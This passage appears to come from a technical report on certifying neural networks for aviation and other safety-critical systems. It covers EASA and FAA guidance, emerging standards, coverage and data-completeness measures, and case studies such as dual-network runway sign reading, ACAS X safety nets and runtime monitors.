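An uncovered neuron is not much more informative. Without the third test, h₃ would be uncovered, and an engineer could work out from its formula that something was wrong. But in a large network, an inactive neuron might respond to a condition missing from the tests, to images that the system will never receive, or to a mixture of features with no name. The developer cannot tell whether to add a test, write a requirement or delete the neuron. Deleting it could damage an intended function, and might not remove an unintended one, which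 may depend on many other neurons.

Cheng and colleagues proposed replacing the link between specification and code with a link between neurons and features, stating the condition under which each neuron activates. They also wanted to supplement testing with formal analysis, which proves mathematically that a network has certain safety properties. Linking neurons to features would make coverage reports easier to read, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Even a neuron that reliably detects snow corresponds only to the condition in a requirement, not to what the system must do when it snows.

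### What Europe asks of a learned system

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published Issue 2 of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. It covers systems that assist people (Level 1) or work in a team with them (Level 2). The paper is not binding, but EASA can use it in individual approvals until formal rules exist.

Its central idea is *learning assurance*, the evidence that developers have found and corrected errors in a data-driven learning process. Learning assurance follows a W-shaped process in which developers first specify, train and verify the model, then convert it into software or hardware for the aircraft and verify it again.

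The applicant, the company seeking approval, first defines the operational design domain as a set of parameters with ranges and dependencies. Some parameters describe the flight or the weather, and others describe the sensor, such as a camera's contrast or the blur caused by vibration. The domain may be narrower than the conditions in which the aircraft flies, for example if the model works only in better weather. EASA expects experts on the wider system and on the model to review the parameters and their ranges.

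EASA also requires developers to be able to trace each dataset back to its source and reproduce every operation performed on it. If a model misreads a runway in fog, an engineer can find out which foggy images it was trained on, but not which weights caused the error.

### Complete and representative data

Completeness and representativeness are separate requirements. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) describes completeness as whether the data cover the combinations of conditions in the domain, and representativeness as whether the data follow the domain's prescribed distribution.

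To check completeness, EASA suggests dividing the input space into boxes, with one dimension for each operating parameter, and counting the data points in each box. This is close to full-strength combinatorial coverage, and the number of boxes grows just as fast. Ten parameters with five ranges each give almost 9.8 million boxes. EASA acknowledges that an assessment usually takes several methods, chosen case by case, and a lot of expert work.

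Another suggestion is principal component analysis, which projects the data onto the two or three directions in which they vary most, so that an engineer can look for empty areas and dense clusters. The plot is easy to make and requires no knowledge of the application. However, an empty area may correspond to a condition that cannot occur, and the plot may not show that a condition is missing, because the directions depend only on the data already collected.

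To check whether a dataset is representative, developers can use standard statistical tests to compare its distribution of altitude, brightness or time of day with the expected one. EASA warns that such parameters may not describe images fully enough, since nobody can list all possible backgrounds. It describes a *distribution discriminator*, a function that estimates the probability that a dataset comes from the right distribution. Developers have to show that this function gives high values for suitable datasets and low values for unsuitable ones. This can be hard, as the automatic validity checks for generated images showed.

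Making a test set more complete can make it less representative. If 0.1% of landings take place on snowy nights, a representative set of 10,000 images contains about ten images of such landings, which is too few to judge the model in those conditions. Adding a thousand more would provide enough, but snowy nights would then be overrepresented. A developer can keep separate test sets for completeness and representativeness, or weight the results by how common each condition is, as in operational testing.

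*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) proposes constructing the domain from recorded data. Each sample gets an affinity score that measures how well the constructed domain supports it, and low-affinity regions indicate gaps in the recordings. Comparing this domain with one that experts wrote independently could reveal mistakes in either. But like latent-space coverage, a domain built only from recordings leaves out conditions that nobody recorded.

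The test data must also be independent of the training data. For safety-related applications, EASA allows no shared data points and prefers real data. Synthetic data can be added where appropriate, for example at the limits of what the aircraft can do. If the developer changes the model because of poor test results, the old test set may no longer be valid, and the developer may have to collect a new one.

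### Bounds on errors outside the training data

EASA asks applicants to provide quantified *generalisation bounds*, which limit how far a model's error in use can differ from its error on the training data. If these errors are E_out and E_in, a bound has the form

Pr[|E_out − E_in| < ε] > 1 − δ,

where ε is the largest acceptable difference and δ is the chance that the statement is wrong. One classical result that EASA cites gives

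ε = √[(d × ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n],

where n is the number of training examples. The quantity d, called the VC dimension, measures how flexible a type of model is. It is the largest number of points that models of this type can label in every possible way.

This bound is of little practical use for large models. With d and n both at one million and δ at 5%, ε is 0.83, so the error in use could be 83 percentage points higher than in training. Reducing ε to one percentage point would take about 124 billion training examples. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for neural networks unless the amount of data is unreasonably large.

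It therefore allows bounds calculated from a separate test set, which do not depend on the model's complexity. Under Hoeffding's inequality, a standard formula, 10,000 independent test inputs give 95% confidence that the true error rate is at most 1.2 percentage points above the measured one.

EASA asks for a bound from learning theory, but in practice a developer can only deliver an estimate from labelled samples. That estimate depends on the operational profile, just as operational testing does.

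### Stability and robustness

EASA separates *stability*, which concerns ordinary fluctuations such as sensor noise, from *robustness*, which concerns adverse conditions. The applicant must check stability across the whole operational design domain, including edge cases. The perturbations used in the tests must match those the system will meet, so someone must measure how noisy a camera is before choosing how much noise to add to its images.

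For robustness, EASA wants tests with difficult conditions inside the domain, such as snow or fog, and with inputs from outside it. It also wants adversarial test cases, which it defines as cases that are not based on requirements but may affect the expected behaviour. These cases are an exception to the usual rule that tests come from requirements, and fuzzers and gradient-based generators have a clear role in producing them. EASA suggests adding the failures they find to the training data. However, the retraining experiments with adversarial examples showed that removing one kind of failure may do little about another.

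Formal methods could replace some of these tests. They can sometimes prove that no change below a certain size alters the network's answer for a given image. EASA considers them promising but notes that current methods appear limited to such local results, so a proof about one runway photograph does not cover another.

Another objective covers the learning algorithm rather than the finished model. Applicants have to analyse how the result of training changes when the training data or the random starting weights change. DeepCrime's repeated training runs produce such evidence, although their purpose is to grade tests.

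### What the European coverage objectives count

After verifying the model, the applicant must check that the verification itself was complete. EASA says that this step supports confidence in the absence of unintended behaviour, so it has a similar purpose to structural coverage in DO-178C. The paper lists four kinds of coverage:

- coverage of the requirements by tests or other verification methods;
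- coverage of all pairs of operational design domain parameters when measuring performance;
- coverage of the whole domain when checking stability;
- coverage of the whole domain by the test data.

All four concern requirements or operating conditions. None of them counts neurons, activations or mutants.

Measuring performance on every pair takes far more tests than including every pair. In the example of five factors with three values each, 11 tests cover all 90 pairs of values. To rule out a failure probability above 1 in 100 for each pair with 95% confidence, a tester needs 299 tests without failure per pair. Each test covers only one of the nine pairs of values for any two factors, so the total is at least 2,691. EASA's wording does not specify how finely to divide each parameter. With ten values per factor instead of three, the minimum rises to 29,900.

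Testing every pair of parameter values will not reveal an unintended response to something outside the list of parameters. If a network has learned to find runways by a particular style of airport lighting, tests can cover all pairs of weather and altitude without exposing this. EASA expects explainability, meaning information that helps developers understand how the model reaches its results, to provide additional assurance against unintended functions. Coverage of the operational design domain therefore replaces part of what structural coverage did, but it cannot identify a part of the model that no requirement explains.

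### Where the European rules stand

EASA has since published two more documents, neither of them final. The first, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, appeared in November 2025 and contains EASA's first proposed regulations on AI. It responds to the European Union's AI Act, whose requirements for high-risk systems have to fit alongside aviation law, and proposes general specifications for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* adds that the proposal covers Level 1 and Level 2 systems.

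Ryan (2026) reported in September, in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, that the comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal is to apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

The other document is the proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper, which EASA (2026) released in June for comment until August 12. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (systems that reason with explicit rules) and Level 3 systems, which may operate with no person present. These additions make testing harder. In reinforcement learning, for example, a program's actions affect its next inputs, so a fixed set of labelled images no longer represents its use.

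In a September 2026 overview of its approach, EASA (2026) includes requirements, verification, robustness tests, performance monitoring and data quality under AI assurance. It also recommends asking whether the evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions. The overview mentions no activation-based coverage measure.

### The American focus on the finished model

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has started from individual applications instead of a general set of objectives. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for aircraft and equipment makers, describe six characteristics that it has presented to industry:

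- precision, or how closely the model's output agrees with the expected output in the data used to develop it;
- behaviour, both inside and outside the operational design domain;
- expected error, a statistical measure of the error when the model makes predictions;
- level of confidence, a statistical assessment of how good the model's calculation is;
- sensitivity, or how much the output changes when the input changes slightly;
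- data completeness, meaning that the development data cover all valid input values.

Applicants are to turn these into requirements for their own system and show that the deployed system meets them. The FAA is concerned that the emerging industry standard concentrates on the development process instead of the product.

Most generic methods run on a finished model, so they fit this approach well. Perturbation tests measure sensitivity, and operational testing estimates expected error. But these results are evidence only once someone has decided what the application needs. A one-degree change in steering angle when the image gets slightly darker may be harmless in one system and dangerous in another.

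In the FAA's six characteristics, "unintended behaviour" means the output for inputs outside the operational design domain, which also differs from the concern behind DO-178C's coverage analysis. The missing warning at (1, 0.4) would therefore count as an error within intended behaviour, because both readings are valid. Tests under the FAA's approach could still reveal it through the expected error, but only if they include enough similar inputs.

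Many questions remain open in the United States too. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report on work done between 2021 and 2024, still describes uncertainty about how to certify applications such as autonomous flight control and collision avoidance.

### The joint standard

Two standards bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, have been working together since 2019 on standards for machine learning in aerospace. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), which both bodies published, assesses whether existing aerospace standards are compatible with machine learning. Their new standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, is meant to fill the gaps in the existing ones.

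The ARP6983 / ED-324 standard has not been published yet. SAE International and EUROCAE's committee slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave a target of June 2026 and reported about 1,800 comments from the first ballot. EUROCAE's page on the committee, *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of December 31, 2026. Supporting information and worked use cases are due in June 2027. The delay affects EASA, which was already worried that the standard would come too late for its own rulemaking.

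The first issue of the new standard will cover only models that learn from labelled data before installation and do not change afterwards, and it will apply only up to level C. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B, and that EASA will not initially accept learned components at those levels either. DO-178C requires MC/DC only at level A, so the neural-network versions of MC/DC are modelled on a requirement for a level that the first issue will not cover.

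The draft addresses expected errors. According to SAE International and EUROCAE, safety in machine learning is "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". Riccio and colleagues similarly hold that a system should allow for its model's errors. The slides also acknowledge that the detailed design a machine produces is not directly traceable to what the system needs to do.

### Cars and other safety-related equipment

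ISO 26262, the main standard for car electronics, deals with hazards caused by malfunctions. It grades functions by automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, and recommends statement, branch or MC/DC coverage of the code depending on the grade. These coverage measures have the same weaknesses for neural networks in cars as in aviation.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that occur without a malfunction. For example, a camera system might work exactly as designed and still miss a pedestrian in low sun. This approach suits trained models better because their dangerous outputs don't always come from a fault. The standard divides driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers have to reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios and look for unknown ones. A test generator can help with the search, but a misread image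 counts as a hazardous scenario only if it could occur on the road and lead to harm.

ISO/PAS 8800 followed in December 2024 and applies the ideas of both standards to AI in road vehicles. Developers who follow it derive safety requirements for the AI component from those of the vehicle, manage the data throughout its life, and assemble the evidence into a safety argument. ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification, which ISO can publish before there is agreement on a full standard.

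For industrial equipment in general, IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels (SILs) with numerical targets. A safety function that rarely has to act, such as an emergency shutdown, must fail less than once in 10 demands at SIL 1 and less than once in 10,000 at SIL 4. By the earlier calculation, showing this with 95% confidence takes 29 independent tests without failure for SIL 1 and 29,956 for SIL 4, both of which are feasible. For functions that operate continuously, showing that even the SIL 1 limit of one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours is met takes about 300,000 hours of testing, or 34 years. Passing such tests is not enough in either case, because the standard also requires measures against design faults throughout development.

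ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, discusses how to use AI in safety functions of this kind. It sorts AI technology into three classes: technology that developers can assess with existing safety standards, technology that needs additional methods, and technology for which no known methods are sufficient. A trained network's class therefore depends partly on whether methods such as those in the preceding sections provide convincing evidence. ISO and IEC intend ISO/IEC TS 22440 to succeed the report.

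### Guidance that does list neuron coverage

ISO/IEC TR 29119-11, a technical report published in 2020 as international guidance on testing, describes neuron coverage, threshold coverage and several criteria based on changes of sign or value between neurons, including sign-sign coverage. It also describes metamorphic testing, combinatorial testing and back-to-back testing, a form of differential testing.

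A developer cannot cite this technical report as a regulatory demand for neuron coverage, because a document of this kind provides information and sets no requirements. It describes testing techniques for AI systems in general and does not set a sufficient score for a given level of risk. Most of the studies that found little or no relationship between neuron coverage and errors appeared in 2020 or later. A newer document, ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, covers applying the 29119 series of testing standards to AI systems.

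### Matching demands to methods

The table compares the main demands with the generic methods that come closest to meeting them.

| Demand | Closest generic method | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements coverage | Metamorphic testing, and generating tests from written requirements | People who know the application must write the requirements and decide which relations have to hold |
| No unintended function | Neuron coverage and searches for failures | Neurons do not trace to requirements, and finding some failures does not show that no others exist |
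| Data completeness | Combinatorial, latent-space and surprise coverage | Combinatorial coverage needs a list of operating conditions, and the other two can miss conditions that are absent from the data |
| Robustness | Fuzzing, gradient-based generation and metamorphic testing | Realistic sizes for the changes, valid images with known answers, and evidence for the whole operational design domain |
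| Failure rate | Operational testing with random or weighted samples | An accurate operational profile, enough independent labelled tests, and a link between model errors and system failures |
| Traceability | Clustering of errors, which can link some failures to gaps in the training data | A link between requirements and individual weights or neurons |

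## How certification projects have dealt with the gap

Developers who want a neural network approved before the new standards are ready have to make up for the missing evidence. Most have limited the harm a wrong answer can do, either by choosing a less critical function for the network or by designing the system around it to contain errors.

### Staying at level D

In *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, Konstantin Dmitriev and two colleagues argue that a neural network can meet the existing aviation rules at level D. They propose training the network before software development starts, as part of designing the wider system. The software team then receives the finished network, a long list of multiplications and additions, and writes code that carries them out. The network serves as the low-level requirements, and the written requirements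 used to develop it become the high-level ones. The idea comes from DO-331, a supplement to DO-178C for software designed as an executable model.

In this scheme, the missing links between weights, requirements and tests concern only low-level requirements, for which DO-178C sets no objectives at level D. The developer's remaining tasks are the ordinary ones of reviewing the high-level requirements, testing the software against them with normal and abnormal inputs, checking that every requirement has a test, and showing that the code works on the aircraft's computer.

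The argument depends on the network learning from labelled examples and on its weights staying fixed after installation. The authority must also agree that training belongs to system design and that the weights count as requirements. The status of the weights is open to dispute because DO-178C has a category, parameter data items, for files such as configuration tables that influence what software does without changing its code. A file of weights fits that description rather well. But developers must verify all the behaviour that results from such a file. Dmitriev and colleagues consider this impossible for a large network, so they do not use the category. An assessor who insisted on it could reject the argument.

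If the argument succeeds, tests against written requirements provide almost all the evidence about what the network does. The design ensures only that a wrong answer has minor effects. Nobody has shown that the network is free of unintended behaviour, because the rules don't require this at level D.

### Two networks and a comparison

The same group built a system that uses a camera on the aircraft to find and read the signs beside runways and taxiways. Its assurance level depends on what the aircraft does with the result. Showing the signs to pilots requires level D, because the pilots still look out of the window. *Runway Sign Classifier* aims for level C, which is required for warning the crew or braking automatically when the aircraft crosses a holding position without permission. Guiding an autonomous aircraft would require level A or B, and the group left that for later work.

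Low-level requirements and statement coverage apply at level C. The group's solution was to add a second network that differs from the first in as many ways as possible.

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Design | YOLOv2, which detects signs in one stage | Faster R-CNN, which first proposes locations and then classifies them |
| Layers in the main part | 19 | 50 |
| Software | MATLAB | Python |
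| Source of images | FlightGear simulator | X-Plane simulator |

Different people developed the two networks. Each network outputs the type of sign and a box around it. A conventional program, the safety monitor, performs differential testing during operation by comparing these outputs. If the sign types match and the boxes overlap enough, the monitor passes on the first network's answer. Otherwise it marks the output as invalid.

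The monitor measures overlap as the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and it requires at least 0.32. If one of two equal boxes lies half a width to the side of the other, they share a third of the total area and just pass. The group chose 0.32 so that the system would be available more than 95% of the time. It did not derive the figure from a limit on wrong answers. (The average overlap on the test images was 0.66. The reported standard deviation of 0.54 is impossible for values between 0 and 1, and the group's fitted curve implies about 0.15.)

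The group examined 23 objectives that apply at level C but not at level D. It reports meeting 14 directly, covering four by testing the model, and justifying five by the architecture. Its detailed list shows more clearly where the evidence came from.

| Basis | Objectives |
|---|---|
| Reviews of requirements, models, test procedures and results | 7 |
| Tests of the networks | 5 |
| The trained networks themselves, and a check that the test images meet the data requirements | 2 |
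| Work on the model in place of tests of the code on the aircraft's computer | 4 |
| Two different networks and the monitor | 4 |
| Left to conventional methods and not carried out | 1 |

The architecture therefore supports four objectives rather than five. They are identifying requirements that do not come from a higher level, tracing the network to the high-level requirements, covering the low-level requirements with tests, and achieving statement coverage. Generic coverage criteria looked most promising for these objectives, but the group used none of those criteria.

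The group argues that a wrong answer gets through only if both networks make the same mistake, so each network needs to meet only level D. But it gives no figure for how often both are wrong together. Littlewood and Strigini explained that some inputs are hard for any program. Fog, for example, can hide a sign from both networks. If neither reports a sign, their outputs agree and the monitor does not flag an error.

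Regulators may also reject the reduction to level D. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA does not allow a learned component to have a lower assurance level just because it is part of a larger system.

The test data are a further weakness. The group tagged each image with its airport, weather, time of day and camera position, so it could count the images for every condition in the requirements. This is a sound way to find missing conditions, but one listing has only 48 snowy images out of 552. Even if all 48 were test images and the system read every one correctly, its failure probability in snow could still be as high as about 6%. All the images came from simulators.

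### A network that recommends a cruising altitude

Collins Aerospace has made more progress with a regulator by taking on a less ambitious project. Its Recommended Cruise Level function uses a small neural network, in place of an algorithm that needs a lot of computing, to suggest the best altitude to the pilots. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, the function was chosen for a low-risk trial at level D.

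Collins gave the FAA a paper with three kinds of evidence:

- the network's design, its intended use and its operational design domain;
- the training data and how Collins collected and prepared them, together with the training procedure, tools and settings;
- test results showing that the network meets its requirements for accuracy and reliability.

The two sides then agreed how this evidence could satisfy the existing rules. They recorded the agreement in an issue paper, which the FAA uses to settle new questions about a particular project. The issue paper applies to several technical standard orders, which are the FAA's minimum standards for types of aircraft equipment. The FAA did not relax its demands even though the network was only one part of the software.

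Tests provided the evidence about the network's performance, and the design left the decision to the pilots. The task was also easier to test than a camera system's, because when a network replaces an existing algorithm, testers can run that algorithm to get the expected answer for any input without labeling data.

Bezzecchi and colleagues, writing before the end of 2025, describe the issue paper as approved, but they give no accuracy figures and do not report that any aircraft flies with the function. An agreed method settles what a company has to show before its product can be approved.

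### Generic methods on aviation data

EASA commissioned a two-year project, MLEAP, to find out which methods could meet the objectives in its concept paper. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried it out and reported the results in EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024). They worked on three applications: transcribing air traffic control speech, finding dents and lightning damage in photographs of aircraft, and avoiding collisions between drones and other aircraft. The targets were a word error rate of 10% for transcription and 95% accuracy for damage detection.

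The consortium reviewed more than 80 references on whether data are complete and representative, then tried the most promising methods, including neuron coverage. On MNIST, it compared 6,000 images held back from the training data with the test set. The two sets activated the network in almost the same way, which the consortium took as a sign of their similarity. At activation thresholds between about 0.3 and 0.5, misclassified digits activated more neurons than correctly classified ones, so unusually high activation might serve as a warning of misclassification.

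That comparison was not possible for the damage photographs, because one photograph can contain several objects, some detected and some missed. The network's apparent activity also changed greatly with the threshold. At 0.1, almost every part of the middle layer was active to some degree, while at 0.55 the first half of the network was mostly inactive. The consortium therefore recommends examining several thresholds. It concluded that the lightning-strike data were probably representative, "at least between the different splits used". But those splits come from one dataset, so the same cases could be missing from all of them.

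Other methods had similar trouble:

- Cleanlab, a tool that looks for mislabelled, duplicate and unusual images, depends on a classifier. With a poor classifier, it grouped 0s with 1s as near duplicates.
- Four measures of how a network separates its classes gave inconclusive results on the damage photographs. Most of them could not run on the lightning-strike pictures, which have only one class.
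- In a table of passengers on the *Titanic*, only 8% of the values were missing, but 79% of the rows were incomplete. Adding the incomplete columns to a model did not consistently raise or lower its accuracy.
- Automatic analysis of speech recordings gave no helpful results.

The consortium also measured entropy, the amount of information in an image. The damage photographs averaged about 7 bits, and the consortium called them simple because the maximum it calculated from the number of pixels was 19.6 or 23.9 bits. If it used the common method of counting 256 brightness levels, however, the maximum is 8 bits, which the photographs nearly reach, so a developer could easily misjudge the complexity of images from such a score.

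No method directly measured completeness or representativeness, and EASA's report advises developers never to rely on a single method. As a first step, it suggests that developers document how they ensured both properties and why they chose those methods, and that experts then judge whether the approach is good enough.

EASA's *MLEAP* summary describes a similar limit for generalisation. The consortium calculated bounds on how much worse a model could do on new data than in training. The bounds were precise enough to be useful for moderately sized networks but inconclusive for deep ones. The consortium also warns that 95% accuracy means little without knowing how the other 5% of answers are distributed. Errors spread thinly over all conditions may be tolerable where the same number concentrated in one condition would not be.

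To assess robustness, the consortium compared statistical tests, formal proofs and methods that rely on expert judgement, such as field trials. Statistical tests are the easiest to set up but cover only a sample of a huge input space. Proofs give stronger guarantees, though mostly for small regions around individual inputs. Field trials show how the whole system behaves but reveal little about why. The consortium recommends combining the methods because each has gaps that another can fill.

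### Storing every mistake

Collision avoidance allows a stronger approach because its inputs are a few numbers, such as distance, direction and speed. Engineers calculate the best advice for each combination in advance and store it in a table. For ACAS X, the planned successor to today's collision-avoidance equipment, the table needs at least 4 gigabytes of memory, while a current flight management computer has about half a gigabyte. A neural network can approximate the table in far less memory, but it gets some entries wrong.

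Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, solve this by running the network on every entry in the table and saving the correct advice as an exception wherever the network is wrong. In use, the system first looks for the current situation among the saved exceptions and runs the network only if it finds no match. They call the combination of a network and its exceptions a *safety net*, and built one for horizontal and one for vertical manoeuvres, using simplified open-source versions of ACAS X. The last row of the table is a calculation for comparison.

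| | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Table entries | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Entries the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the exceptions | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Plain list of advice, one byte per entry | 2.05 MiB | 34.8 MiB |

The comparison with 4 GiB makes the saving look larger than it is. Both safety nets use more memory than a plain list of the same answers, which would need no network. Christensen and colleagues stress that their versions are far smaller than the real system, and estimate that a more compact format would cut the vertical safety net to about 20 MiB. No one yet knows whether the method saves space at full scale.

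The certification argument does not depend on size. In this design, the network's accuracy affects only how many exceptions the system must store. The developers have tested every entry, so they need no statistical estimate of the network's performance on unseen entries. They also use the same data for training and testing, which would normally break EASA's rule on independent test data. This is reasonable here because the network only has to reproduce a known table.

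The guarantee covers only the entries in the table. In flight, the distance to another aircraft can take any value, and the system rounds each situation to the nearest entry. If the 41 directions in the horizontal table are evenly spaced, they are 9 degrees apart, so rounding can change an aircraft's direction by up to 4.5 degrees. The original tables interpolate between entries instead of rounding. Christensen and colleagues describe an earlier safety net that used formal proofs to check continuous regions between the entries, but only for a reduced problem with fixed speeds.

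The table itself must also be correct. The horizontal version assumes that both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second, so even perfect agreement with it is no evidence of how the system would handle faster aircraft. The method cannot work for cameras, because nobody could list every possible image.

### Monitors and the burden of proof

Where exhaustive testing is impossible, designers can add a *runtime monitor*, a component that checks the network during use and intervenes when it detects a possible problem. An output monitor checks the network's answers, for example by comparing those of the two sign-reading networks. An input monitor checks for data unlike the training data, such as a snowy runway when the training images had no snow, and signals the system not to rely on the network. Surprise adequacy and the autoencoder checks for generated images can both be used as input monitors.

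A monitor needs a safe fallback when it intervenes. An aircraft on the ground can stop or leave the decision to the pilot, but one about to land needs another way to land. ASTM F3269, a standard for *run-time assurance*, describes one solution, in which the monitor switches from the complex function to a simpler one that engineers can verify by ordinary methods.

False alarms limit how strict a monitor can be. If a network gets one input in 1,000 wrong and the monitor wrongly rejects 1% of correct answers, there are about ten false alarms for every real error. Pilots may start to ignore the warnings, and a system that keeps switching itself off is of little use.

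Critics object that a monitor only shifts the burden of proof, because someone must then show that the monitor works. Suppose the network errs on one input in 1,000 and the monitor misses at most 1% of those errors, so that an undetected error occurs at most once in 100,000 inputs. To show the 1% limit with 95% confidence, a tester needs a sample of 299 network errors, all caught by the monitor. Finding that many errors takes about 299,000 randomly chosen, labelled inputs. Testing the whole system directly for a rate of 1 in 100,000 at the same confidence takes about 300,000, so the monitor makes the system safer but does not reduce the number of tests needed to prove it.

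Supporters reply that engineers need not rely on such tests, because a monitor can be much simpler than the network. A programmer can write requirements for a comparison of two boxes, trace each line of code to them and test it with full MC/DC. This shows that the monitor does what its designers specified, but not that the specification catches the dangerous errors. Even a correct comparison will let through any mistake that both networks share.

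The argument for using a monitor is strongest when the monitor enforces a physical limit. If a conventional program prevents an aircraft from banking beyond a safe angle, the limit holds whatever the network outputs, so engineers do not need to know how often the network errs. But this works only for dangers that engineers can define using reliable measurements, and such a limit cannot detect, for example, that a sign in a camera image has been missed.

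The reply is weakest for monitors that are learned. Such a monitor can miss most of what it is meant to catch, as SelfOracle did with invalid generated images. An aircraft maker that used one would face the same questions about training data, thresholds and unseen conditions as it does for the original network.

### Combining the evidence in a safety argument

In most of these cases no single measure is enough, so developers need a way to show how several measures work together. A *safety argument* divides a claim about the system into smaller and smaller claims until each one rests on evidence. AMLAS, which Richard Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published in 2021, is a guide to building such arguments for machine learning. Bezzecchi and colleagues list it among the sources for the joint aviation standard.

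AMLAS has six stages, and the runway sign system can illustrate them:

1. Define the component's role and the hazards it could contribute to, such as crossing a holding position without permission.
2. Turn these into requirements for the model, such as the largest acceptable share of missed signs in fog.
3. Show that the data suit those requirements, with enough foggy images from the right airports.
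4. Justify the choice of model and how the developers trained it.
5. Verify the model against the requirements with data that the training team did not use.
6. Integrate the model into the system, test it there, and monitor whether the assumptions still hold in use.

Generic methods can help at several of these stages. Combinatorial coverage can support the claim about data in stage 3, and metamorphic tests or operational testing can support stage 5. The monitor and the fallback belong to stage 6, where the developer has to explain what happens when the model is wrong. A neuron coverage score doesn't clearly fit any stage, because it doesn't support a claim about any hazard.

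Christensen and colleagues describe earlier work that built an argument of this kind for a collision-avoidance safety net. That work set out the claims in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard diagram format, and attached formal proofs and performance measurements to them.

Such a diagram makes missing evidence easier for an assessor to find, but it cannot supply that evidence. For the runway signs, one branch would have to include the claim that the two networks rarely make the same mistake, and the developers would have no measured rate of shared mistakes to support it.
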